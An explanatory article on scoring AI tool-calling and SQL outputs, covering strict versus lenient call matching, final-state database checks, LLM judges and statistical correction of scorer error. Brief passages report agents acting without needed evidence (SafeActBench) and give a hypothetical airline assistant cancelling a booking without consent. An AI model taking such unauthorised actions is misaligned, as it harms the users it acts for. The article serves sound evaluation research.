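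A call passes if any of the three rules accepts it, so the combination rejects fewer correct calls than each rule alone but accepts every wrong call that any of them accepts. Zhong and colleagues report success rates for the three rules together, so their results don't show how many calls passed because of each rule or how many of those calls were correct.

The annotators also reduced the need for lenient scoring by editing the data. A search for New York can return separate location ids for downtown, the airports and various attractions, and a model could reasonably continue with any of them. The annotators deleted all but one, which makes the reference path the only valid one but also makes the data tidier than what the model will encounter in use.

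### The same outputs scored twice

Popescu and colleagues scored models on API-Bank with the benchmark's own functional check and with exact match, which required the same API name and the same arguments after light normalisation. Most of their models are small. These are the results for four released models and one, Ouro-2.6B, that they had fine-tuned:

| Model | Exact match | Functional check | Gap in points |
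|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 77.1% | 79.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 79.9% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.3% | 78.7% | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 78.8% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0% | 79.4% | 5.4 |

If every exact match also passes the functional check, exact match rejected about 1 in 15 of Qwen3-1.7B's working calls and 1 in 24 of Qwen3-8B's. The smallest model ranks last by exact match but third by the functional check. The spread between the five models also shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.2, which means much of the apparent difference between them came from how they write arguments. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 71.2% on both checks.

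The gap can be much larger for longer outputs. *Less Is More* (2026) had models write queries over a graph of a program's code. One model scored 26.7% by exact match and 43.3% by comparing query results.

A bigger study of API calls reaches more dramatic figures, but they need some unpacking. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, needed correctness labels to train a program that sends each request to the cheapest suitable model. They scored GPT-5.3-chat's calls on five datasets with BFCL's AST checker and with a corrected checker of their own:

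| Dataset | Entries | BFCL's checker | Corrected checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% |
| CONFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% |

Across all five, accuracy rises from 35.08% to 85.84%. Most of that rise is weak evidence about the leaderboard itself. BFCL's checker stops when a tool definition contains the type "object", which is standard elsewhere, and it treats a list of lists as a set of alternatives even when the parameter is a nested list. A score of 0 on 506 entries looks like the result of an unreadable format rather than a model getting everything wrong. The figures show the risk of using the checker on new data.

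On BFCL's own questions, the gap is 2.6 points. The corrected checker accepted 67 calls that BFCL's checker had rejected, and rejected 6 that BFCL's checker had accepted. Besides the two format problems, Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to lists in a different order, omitted defaults, and strings that differ in case, punctuation or date format.

Some of the 67 may be wrong calls, though, because Agarwal and colleagues count every disagreement as the old checker's mistake. They tested the new checker with unit tests, manual review of random entries and an LLM judge. But it ignores order when comparing simple lists, which works for ingredients but not for coordinates. In one BFCL question that Popescu and colleagues quote, the reference location for the weather in Ottawa is `[45.4215, -75.6972]`. A call with the numbers swapped would request the weather in Antarctica, and an unordered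 comparison would accept it. The new checker also accepts differently worded strings if a small language model rates their similarity at 0.85 or higher. Two sentences that differ only in "buy" and "sell" could well pass that threshold.

Forgiving omitted arguments can by itself account for a large gap between strict and lenient scores. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) tests small models that turn requests into phone actions. Under strict matching, a model fine-tuned for the extended set of actions scored 76.5% on 965 test requests. Its developers then rescored the same outputs, checking only the function names and required arguments and excusing two yes-or-no settings that the phone fills in as "no" when they are missing, and the score rose to 100.0%. Another fine-tuned model rose from 76.5% to 96.0%. Google's model for the original set of actions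 stayed at 17.2% because its mistakes were in choosing the function.

The 100% overstates correctness. The rule lets a model omit the setting that decides whether the phone dials, even when the reference sets it to "yes", and the phone then won't place the call the user asked for. The rule also accepts wrong values in optional arguments. Agarwal and colleagues' version is safer because it excuses an omission only when the documented default equals the reference's value.

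None of these comparisons includes human verdicts on the calls. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had annotators review a program's scores on 120 difficult records. The annotators agreed with its verdict on the parameters in 82.5% of cases, the lowest rate among the program's four measures. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, they accepted values that the program had marked down. They could see the program's scores while they worked, which probably raised the agreement rate.

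The annotators also disagreed with the program about the choice of tool in nine records, in some cases because two tools with different names did the same job. A list of accepted argument values doesn't help in those cases, because an AST check rejects any call whose function name differs from the reference. Zhong and colleagues removed overlapping functions from each task for this reason. Two of their tools could find a city's coordinates, so they never offered the model both at once.

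## Scoring a sequence of API calls

Many requests take several API calls, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones. The most direct way to score them is strict matching against a reference trajectory, the annotator's sequence of API calls for the task. A prediction passes only if it contains the same calls in the same order. A correct prediction can therefore fail because an individual call differs from its reference, as in single-call scoring, or because it uses different calls or a different order.

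Suppose Okafor has a flight from Boston to New York on 11 May and asks the airline's assistant to move it to 12 May. The ticket is basic economy, and the airline doesn't allow changes to those, so the assistant has to offer to cancel it and book a new one. (Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, use a similar case to introduce their benchmark for customer-service agents.) Okafor agrees, and the reference trajectory is

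```python
get_customer("okafor")
get_reservation("R1")
search_flights("Boston", "New York", "12 May")
get_baggage_rules("basic economy")
cancel_reservation("R1")
book_flight("okafor", "F20", payment="card")
```

The first four calls only read data. Okafor gave the booking code, the route and the new date at the start, so none of these lookups needs the result of another. A model can make them in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, but strict matching accepts only one, so a model that chose the order at random would fail 23 times out of 24 even if every call was correct.

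Strict matching also rejects a model that makes an extra call to view the seat map, which changes nothing, and one that finds flight F20 with a direct-flight search tool instead of the general one. It even rejects a model that books 13 May by mistake, cancels that booking and then books the right day, though Okafor ends up on the right plane.

### Looser ways of matching the calls

The smallest relaxation is to ignore the order. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, describe AuditKIT, a library that does this. It pairs each predicted call with at most one reference call and computes

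$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matched calls}}{\text{predicted calls}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matched calls}}{\text{reference calls}}$$

The run with the extra seat-map call has a recall of 6/6 and a precision of 6/7, so a scorer that requires only full recall accepts it. But that scorer also accepts a run that also cancels another of Okafor's bookings, because it treats an extra call that writes data like an extra call that reads it.

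A scorer can fail a correct run by pairing its calls with the wrong reference calls. Suppose the reference lists a search for any flight to New York, then a search for flights to New York on 12 May, and the scorer lets a prediction include more arguments than the reference. The model makes the dated search first and the open one second. A scorer that gives each prediction the first reference it fits will pair the dated search with the open reference, leaving the open search without a match. AuditKIT avoids this by looking for the pairing with the most matches. Arora and colleagues found first-fit pairing in the code of BFCL and two evaluation libraries.

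A scorer that ignores order accepts all 720 arrangements of the six calls, including those that cancel the old ticket before checking for a seat on 12 May. A stricter scorer uses a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each call to the calls that need its result, and accepts only orders that follow the arrows. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores part of its benchmark, SafeActBench, this way. If the four lookups can come in any order, and the cancellation and the new booking both need all four but can come in either order, 24 × 2 = 48 of the 720 arrangements pass.

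AuditKIT can also group the reference into turns, so that `[[a, b], [c]]` means a model should make calls `a` and `b` together and then `c`. This helps find slow agents that make independent calls one at a time. But a slow agent can still do the job correctly, and Arora and colleagues point out that these scores measure how closely a run follows the reference's structure, not whether it succeeds.

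A graph doesn't help when the model uses different tools. Fan, Ding and colleagues (2025) give a route-planning example in *MCPToolBench++*. Some models call the planner once with two addresses, while others convert each address to coordinates before calling it, for three calls in total. Fan and colleagues compare only the last call in each branch of the graph, so differences in the earlier steps don't count. But in this example the last calls also differ, because one passes addresses and the other coordinates.

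The annotator can instead list several acceptable routes. AuditKIT scores the run against the route that fits the prediction best, which makes the score optimistic, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. As with lists of reference queries, a correct route that isn't listed fails until someone adds it. Okafor's request already has four routes, because the model can use either of two search tools and can skip the baggage lookup.

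ToolSandbox, a benchmark of conversations with stateful tools, scores agents using milestones. According to Lin and colleagues, it arranges the milestones in a graph and scores intermediate states and the order in which the agent reaches them. For Okafor, the milestones might be "R1 is cancelled" and "Okafor has a seat on F20". Because a milestone can describe a state instead of a call, the score doesn't have to depend on which search tool found the flight. The annotator still has to decide which intermediate states every good run must reach.

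### Comparing the final state

A final-state check goes one step further and scores the task by the state of the data after all calls, whatever path led there. It does for trajectories what execution accuracy does for queries. τ-bench has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline, and its scorer works as follows:

1. Load a fresh database. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see, and the agent talks to the customer and makes API calls until the customer ends the conversation.
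2. Take the database that results from the reference's write calls, the ones that change data. Set $r_{\text{action}}$ to 1 if the agent's database is identical to it and to 0 otherwise.
3. If the customer asked for information, look for the required strings in the agent's messages. Set $r_{\text{output}}$ to 0 if any of them is missing and to 1 otherwise.
4. Multiply the two:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

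In one task, a customer can either return a water bottle or exchange two other items for cheaper ones. She wants whichever saves more and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if returning the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

Here is how three scorers treat six ways of handling Okafor's flight:

| What the assistant does | Strict match | Any order, extra calls allowed | Final state |
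|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for flights before opening the reservation | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Also looks at the seat map | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Finds F20 with the direct-flight search tool | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Books 13 May by mistake, cancels that, books 12 May | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Books both 12 May and 13 May | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Cancels and rebooks without asking Okafor | accepts | accepts | accepts |

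The first three runs are correct, and only the final-state check accepts all of them. It also rejects the double booking, which any-order matching accepts. The last run makes the same API calls as the reference, but it is wrong because it cancels a ticket without the passenger's consent.

The corrected mistake fails because the database still contains the cancelled booking for 13 May. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested a similar case on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They added a booking and its cancellation to the end of six reference trajectories. The scorer failed all six because it compares a hash of the whole database, a short code that changes if any value does. That result is fair if the airline charges for cancellations, but most customers wouldn't mind if cancelling is free.

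Other benchmarks compare states less literally. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines five checks, and each task uses some of them: the database comparison, the required strings, conditions on the final state, plain-language conditions on the conversation, and whether every action of the reference occurs somewhere in the run. The last check again compares the run with part of the reference trajectory. The telecom tasks, in which the simulated customer also has a phone to operate, use only conditions on the final state, such as "the phone has service", so a leftover change elsewhere doesn't affect the score. AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps for coding agents, and the multi-turn part of BFCL also score the final state.

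*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, requires an exact match of every changed row and gives no partial credit. Its 323 tasks, modelled on a game, a music service and a meeting app, change about 25 rows on average and up to 221. A language model wrote the tasks and recorded the changes. Three other model runs, with full access to the database, then tried to reproduce the changes, and Zheng and colleagues kept a task if at least two succeeded. They also removed tasks that a weak model solved easily. That filter can leave in tasks with faulty references, because they look hard too. The three validation runs have to catch those, and they can't if they misread the request in the same way as the model that wrote the task.

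### How much strict matching costs

Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024) scored the same outputs both ways in *NESTFUL*, a benchmark of more than 1,800 tasks in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. Most of the tasks come from mathematical word problems. One asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet on a side. The reference computes the square's area, divides by 2, divides by π and takes the square root, which gives 1.3564. A model that divides by π before dividing by 2 gets the same radius with a different sequence of calls.

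Full-sequence match requires the reference's calls and arguments. The other score, which Basu and colleagues call the win rate, requires that the calls run and produce the reference's answer. These are results with three worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Full-sequence match | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 60% |
| Hammer2.0-7b | 22% | 25% |
| Granite-20B-FunctionCalling | 21% | 20% |
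| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 11% |
| xLAM-8x22b | 17% | 6% |

GPT-4o scores 60 on final answers, and at least 32 of those points, more than half, come from call sequences that differ from the reference. Basu and colleagues attribute such gaps between answer and sequence scores to models that reach the right answer through different calls. Strict matching also hides most of the difference between the models. GPT-4o leads the much smaller Hammer model by 6 points on sequences and by 35 on answers.

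In the bottom three rows, some predictions matched the reference but didn't win. This is odd because Basu and colleagues kept only tasks whose reference produces the right answer when executed, so a prediction identical to the reference should always win. The output must be processed somewhat differently for the two scores. One possible cause is the variable names that carry a result from one call to the next, which the models often got wrong. If so, some of the 28% for GPT-4o may not be working sequences either, and correct answers from sequences that differ from the reference would account for more than 32 points.

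As with API-Bank's calculator task, a right answer doesn't prove that the model used the tools. When Basu and colleagues let models work step by step, the better models sometimes supplied a result from memory instead of calling the tool for it.

### Wrong runs that end in the right state

If a request doesn't call for any change to the database, an agent that does nothing leaves it in the right state. The agent can then fail only by omitting required strings, and not every task has them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reported that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes, as Bellibatlu and colleagues note.

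An agent can also reach the right state by a path it shouldn't have taken. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass is necessary but may not be sufficient, because an agent might return an item without the confirmation that the shop's policy requires. Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench around this problem. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge, C2. An agent might look up a different charge, C1, see the same amount and refund C2. The refund may well be correct, but the agent never checked that C2 was a duplicate.

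The scorer records which facts the agent has established, for which item, and when in the run. In tasks that call for a single action, the agent acted before it had the evidence it needed in 37% to 67% of the runs in which it acted at all, depending on the model and the software around it. These percentages don't measure how many of the premature actions ended in the right state, so they aren't false positive rates for a final-state check.

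In a follow-up experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable for 43 of these tasks. Three agents still acted in 47% to 53% of the runs. An agent that acts without reading the records passes a final-state check whenever the records happen to allow the action, just as a query without its price condition passes when Okafor has no expensive books. For 22 tasks, Lin and colleagues changed a field so that the action was no longer allowed, the equivalent of a counterexample database. The agents then acted 55 to 70 percentage points less often, so most of them did read the records at least some of the time.

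Checking the evidence makes the scorer stricter and can cause new false negatives. Each task's author decides what an agent must establish before acting, so an agent that acts for another good reason fails. All 656 of the authors' own solutions pass the scorer, so no task is impossible, but some requirements may still be too narrow.

### Correct runs that a final-state check rejects

A final-state check still accepts only one outcome, so when a request has several good outcomes, it can mark a correct one wrong, as happens with ambiguous questions in SQL. If Okafor doesn't mention a payment method, paying for the booking by gift card or by credit card is equally correct, but the resulting databases differ. Yao and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting the customer's instruction until it allowed only one outcome. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every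 task that it rarely or never solved. A low success rate doesn't prove that a reference is faulty, but it's a sensible way to choose which references to check first.

Checking for required strings also causes scoring errors. An agent fails if it rounds 54.04 to "about 54 dollars", even though that tells the customer what she wanted to know, and it passes if it gives 54.04 as the price of the wrong item.

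*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) audited 496 runs on four benchmarks to measure how often such scorers are wrong. Three experts read the full record of each run, including the calls, the changes to the data and the final reply, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. This took about 11 minutes per run. Two of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, use an LLM judge and get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

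| Benchmark | Scorer | Agent | Runs | Verdicts the experts disagreed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | database and reply checks | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | AST and state checks | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Vaghasiya and colleagues report wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted runs separately only for τ²-bench. The scorer rejected 8 correct runs (7.1% of all runs) and accepted 3 incorrect ones (2.7%), which made the agent's score about 4.5 points too low. These figures may not hold for other models, because the study tested only one agent on each benchmark and false negative rates for SQL scorers varied widely between systems.

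In one of the 8 false negatives, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. (The audit lists the case among τ²-bench's shop tasks, although it's about flights.) The agent made all five expected calls, and the database matched the reference. The two remaining reservations cost 402 and 306 dollars, and the agent correctly gave the total as 708. The run failed because the scorer checked for the string "1628", a reference total that wrongly included 920 dollars for the flights being cancelled.

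In one of the 3 false positives, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the conversation to a human without making any return. The run passed because the reference also left the database unchanged. The reference may have been wrong, or the shop's policy may have ruled out the returns, in which case the agent did the right thing. The description of the case doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

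Vaghasiya and colleagues audited 50 multi-turn BFCL conversations. The scorer failed 25 of them, 20 because the final data didn't match and 5 because the model had returned an empty response. Some of the 20 were real failures, such as a forgotten action. In others, the difference was unrelated to the request or was only punctuation, or the scorer had stopped the run before the agent could correct an earlier step. They don't report how many of the 20 had each cause.

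LLM judges did no better, and they added randomness. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent through LiveMCPBench 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. That is close to the roughly 4.7 points expected if every task independently had a 69.4% chance (the average score) of passing in each run. Part of the variation comes from the agent, which doesn't act the same way twice, and the rest comes from the judge, which writes new criteria for every task in every run.

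In the audit, Vaghasiya and colleagues also present their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. It checks specific facts about the final state, such as whether a file exists, and uses an LLM judge only for things like the wording of a reply. The experts judged 365 of its 420 runs successful. The scorer rejected 19 of those, about 5%, and accepted none of the failures. It rejected 6 of GPT-4o mini's 64 successful runs and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 66. The tasks and most of the models differ from those in the table, so the comparison with the other benchmarks is loose, as Vaghasiya and colleagues say.

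### Faults in the tools themselves

All of these checks assume that the simulated tools work as described. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested that assumption in September 2026 by turning each tool's description into a list of conditions, calling the tool on a fresh database, and comparing the data before and after. They confirmed seven faults among 34 tools in four benchmarks, as well as one problem in a scorer.

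One fault is in a τ²-bench telecom tool that adds mobile data to a customer's line. Its description says that the line must be active, but someone had commented out the check. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool on a suspended line, the customer received 40 GB and an 80-dollar bill. They then changed the references for all 1,120 tasks that use this tool, so that each suspended the line first and reactivated it afterwards. The scorer gave all 1,120 runs full marks. After they repaired the tool, the scorer failed all 1,120 because the data never arrived. None of the original references triggers the fault, so these runs don't show how often a real agent would.

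MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records, is the clearest case of a check on single calls that looks like a check on the final state. When an agent sends a request to add something to a record, the tool replies that it has executed the request, but the record never changes. The paper explains this shortcut, but the agent has no way of knowing about it. The scorer looks for that reply and for the right content in the request, so the success rate for these tasks measures whether the agent wrote a correct request. An agent that reads the record back to verify its work will find its entry missing and might reasonably send the request again.

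Bellibatlu and colleagues found that at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data in AgentDojo, a benchmark about the security of tool use, don't match their descriptions. One tool cancels a calendar event, but the event stays in the calendar's listings when it should disappear. The true number of mismatches could be higher, since the program they used to check the tools missed most of the faults they planted to test it.

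### When there is no database to check

Real services are hard to test against. Fan and colleagues found that on their browser tasks, Qwen3-coder's calls matched the reference 89% of the time but produced the expected result only 29% of the time. They name the tools' success rate as one of the main influences on the second score. Simulated services avoid this problem but take a lot of work to build. AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. AuditKIT gives no score to runs without a recorded final state, which at least doesn't count a missing measurement as a failure.

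In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal use language models in place of the database. The annotator writes a scenario with the user's goal, the facts about the account, and the expected final state. One model plays the user and another plays the tools. After each call, a third model reads the whole conversation and records what the database would now contain. If the goal is to add 100 dollars to a balance and the tool reports success, the recorded balance goes up by 100 dollars. A last model compares the final record and the agent's replies with the scenario. Different sequences of calls that reach the same result count equally, as in τ-bench.

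Inferring the state can introduce errors at every step that a real database wouldn't make. Three people checked 50 of the inferred states and found 92% of them correct. Chuang and colleagues report more than 90% agreement between the final judge and human experts, but that seems to be an average over three questions. The score depends on whether the agent reached the goal, and on that question both experts and the judge gave the same answer in 82.7% of conversations. They agreed in 94.7% on the other two questions, which asked whether the simulated user or tools had made something up. The sample was small, and neither 82.7% nor 94.7% corresponds to a whole number of the 50 conversations described. Three-way agreement also falls whenever the two experts disagree with each other, so the judge's own error rate on the goal question is probably lower than 17%.

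The choice of judge affects the scores more than the ranking. Chuang and colleagues first used an OpenAI model for every role. When they kept a GPT-5 model for the simulation but made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge, all five agents scored 5 to 12 points lower. GPT-5's score fell from 85.8% to 75.8%. The ranking stayed the same, both in this setup and when Gemini filled every role. Without a real database, people would have to read the conversations to tell which judge's scores are more accurate.

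## Building a scorer and measuring its errors

Every check described so far sometimes gives wrong results. An evaluator can arrange the checks so that the quick ones decide most outputs, then estimate how often the combined scorer is wrong.

### Writing the acceptance rules

Every choice about how to compare results trades one kind of error for the other. The right choice depends on what people do with the output, so the rules should come first. These could serve for the bookshop and the airline:

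| Decision | SQL for the bookshop | Calls for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Rows in any order unless the user asks for a sorted list | Lookups in any order, but no cancellation before the customer agrees |
| Extras | One extra column is fine, `SELECT *` isn't | Extra calls that read data are fine, extra calls that change it aren't |
| Values | Numbers may differ by one part in a million | A missing argument counts as its documented default |
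| Several right answers | Return all tied rows | Any payment method on file, if the customer named none |

The system under test needs to know these rules too. If a question asks for the oldest person, the system could return everyone who shares the highest age, pick one of them at random, or first check that there is only one. Renggli and colleagues argue that the instructions should specify which to do, and that the scoring should follow them. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) also recommends fixing each label's definition before anyone sees the results. A rule written after reading one system's outputs will tend to suit that system.

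### The order of the checks

For SQL, a reasonable order is:

1. Parse the prediction and compare it with each reference. If one is identical apart from spacing, capitals of keywords and aliases, accept the prediction.
2. Run the prediction. If it fails, reject it and store the error message.
3. Run the references too, on the test database and on several generated ones. If the prediction matches one reference on all of them, accept it.
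4. Send everything else to an LLM judge with the question, the rules, the queries and the results.
5. Let a person decide the cases in which the judge is unsure or blames the reference.

Step 4 includes predictions that match on the real database but not on a generated one. On BIRD, most such mismatches came from faulty references, so a scorer shouldn't reject these predictions automatically.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues' toolkit saves money in a similar way, by skipping the judge when a comparison that tolerates extra or missing columns already finds a match. It therefore doesn't check for lucky matches, whereas FLEX and ROSE send matching results to a judge as well. The generated databases in step 3 catch many lucky matches without a language model, and the labelled sample described below shows how many remain.

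API calls need a different procedure because they can change data. A scorer can run a query any number of times, but each run of an agent that books flights needs a fresh copy of the database. The scorer first checks the function names, required arguments and types. For a single call, it then fills in the documented defaults and checks the values against the lists of accepted values. For a longer task, it compares the final state and checks any rules that can't be checked from that state, such as asking before cancelling. The judge handles free text and the remaining mismatches.

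Arora and colleagues keep the verified outcome of a run separate from scores for the path it took, so a judge's impression that a task looks complete can't replace a check of the data. If the program can't read a judge's reply, they record an error instead of a zero. The scorer excludes these errors from the average and reports how many there were.

The scorer should record which check decided each verdict and why. In Hassanzadeh and colleagues' dashboard, a user can filter for predictions that failed the execution check but passed the judge, then read the judge's explanations. If several systems fail a question for the same reason, the reference is the first thing to inspect.

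Stored reasons also let you measure each check separately. Crayton studied a scorer that flagged answers making unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists, using rules for clear cases and a judge for unclear ones. In a sample of 550 difficult responses, the F1 score was 0.76 where the rules decided and 0.55 where the judge did. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. The judge received the harder cases, so its lower score doesn't show that the rules would have done better on them.

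### Labelling a sample

To estimate a scorer's error rates, people have to label a sample that includes both outputs it accepted and outputs it rejected. The labels give estimates of its sensitivity $s$, the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and its specificity $t$, the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. Pourreza and Rafiei's annotators saw only questions that both systems had failed, so their study couldn't count lucky matches.

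Suppose the scorer accepts 550 of 1,000 predictions, and experts label 100 random predictions from each group:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 550 | 450 |
| Labelled predictions | 100 | 100 |
| Correct among the labelled | 98 | 51 |
| Estimated correct in the whole group | 539 | 230 |
| Estimated wrong in the whole group | 11 | 220 |

This gives $s = 539/769 \approx 0.70$ and $t = 220/231 \approx 0.95$. Using the raw labels without scaling each group up to its full size would give a sensitivity of 98/149, or 0.66, because rejected predictions make up half of the sample but only 45% of the whole.

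The labellers should see the question, the database, the rules and the output, but not the scorer's verdict, the system's name or whether the results matched. Two people should independently label at least part of the sample, and any output they disagree on should stay in the sample, marked as disputed. The ROSE study instead showed its experts whether the results matched and dropped the disputed cases.

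A sample of difficult cases is good for finding a scorer's faults but not for estimating how often they occur. For one of the prompts Crayton tested, 67% of the scorer's flags were correct in the difficult sample and 96% in a balanced one.

### From the measured score to the true accuracy

Let $c$ be the true accuracy and $m$ the share of outputs that the scorer accepts. Correct outputs make up a share $c$ of the total, and the scorer accepts $s$ of them. Wrong outputs make up $1-c$, and the scorer accepts $1-t$ of those. Adding the two gives

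$$m = s\,c + (1-t)(1-c).$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with $c$ gives $m = (s+t-1)\,c + (1-t)$, and therefore

$$c = \frac{m+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. With $m = 0.55$, $s = 0.70$ and $t = 0.95$,

$$c = \frac{0.55+0.95-1}{0.70+0.95-1} = \frac{0.50}{0.65} \approx 0.77.$$

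In the example, about 769 of the 1,000 predictions are correct. The scorer accepts 550 predictions, of which 538 are correct and 12 are wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scorer's two errors cancel when a system's true accuracy is $c = (1-t)/(2-s-t)$, which is 0.14 here. This scorer underestimates every system with a true accuracy above 14% and overestimates every system below it. The threshold for the scorer in the first section is 26%, so it overstated the weak model, whose true accuracy was 21%.

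The denominator $s+t-1$ measures how well the scorer separates correct outputs from wrong ones. If the scorer accepts both equally often, the denominator is 0 and no correction is possible. Even with a nonzero denominator, the formula can mislead at extreme values. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that found about a fifth of the failure patterns in transaction agents. If such a judge never raises a false alarm and reports no failures, the formula also returns zero failures, however many the judge missed.

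### How many labels are enough

The formula treats $s$ and $t$ as known, but they come from a small sample. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) \approx \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + c^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{k_1} + (1-c)^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{k_0}}{(s+t-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scored outputs, and $k_1$ and $k_0$ are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs among the labelled ones. For the example with $n = 1{,}000$, the 95% intervals (1.96 standard errors either way) are:

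| Labelled correct | Labelled wrong | Interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.70 to 0.84 |

With 80 labels, the corrected score is hardly worth reporting. Most of the uncertainty comes from $s$, so labelling additional correct outputs helps most. Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb would put about 150 of 200 labels on correct outputs, which narrows the interval to about 10 points either way. A random sample from this system would have roughly that mix.

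Those 200 labels also have a simpler use. If they come from a random sample of the system's own outputs, the share labelled correct estimates $c$ to within about 6 points either way. Combining the two labelled groups in the earlier table, weighted by size, gives 0.77 with a margin of about 5 points. Both estimates are better than the formula's. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Human labels alone gave a more precise result there than any corrected judge, though the correction gave the more precise result on an easier benchmark.

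The formula is therefore most useful when new labels aren't available, for example when the same system runs on new questions. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of correct outputs changes, provided that $s$ and $t$ stay the same.

### When the error rates differ between systems

Error rates often don't stay the same from one system to another, and the difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A writes SQL in the annotators' style and system B doesn't. The scorer accepts 95% of A's correct queries but only 70% of B's, and rejects 95% of the wrong queries from either:

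$$m_A = 0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.59$$

$$m_B = 0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.05 \times 0.25 \approx 0.54$$

In this hypothetical example, A leads B by 5 points on the leaderboard, although B's true accuracy is 15 points higher. Real rankings on Spider and BIRD have also changed with the choice of metric and after references were corrected.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.75 |
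| Measured score | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Corrected with the system's own $s$ | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Corrected with the average $s$ of 0.825 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Correcting both scores with the same rates can't fix the ranking, because the formula always gives the higher score the higher result. It also widens A's false lead from 5 points to 7.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this effect in real data. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points *behind*. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. With separate error rates, the interval no longer ruled out a Gemma lead, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was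 better. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($s+t-1$ was 0.09), which no correction formula can fix.

The safer way to compare two systems is to label their answers to the same questions. Crayton compared prompts this way. One gap between prompts was 11.3 points by the automatic scorer. Correcting it with error rates from 48 labels per prompt gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling 300 matched pairs directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The labels came from another language model, so the study is better evidence for the advantage of matched cases than for the size of the true gap.

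### When the score is a training reward

Scoring errors do more damage in reinforcement learning because the model learns from the scores. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the model writes several answers to each question. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

The faulty reference for the question about the cheapest books returns only one title. If five of eight predictions copy its approach, two return both tied titles, and one has a syntax error, then a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise averages 0.625. The five flawed queries score 0.375 above the average, and the two correct ones score 0.625 below it, the same as the syntax error, so the model learns to drop tied rows.

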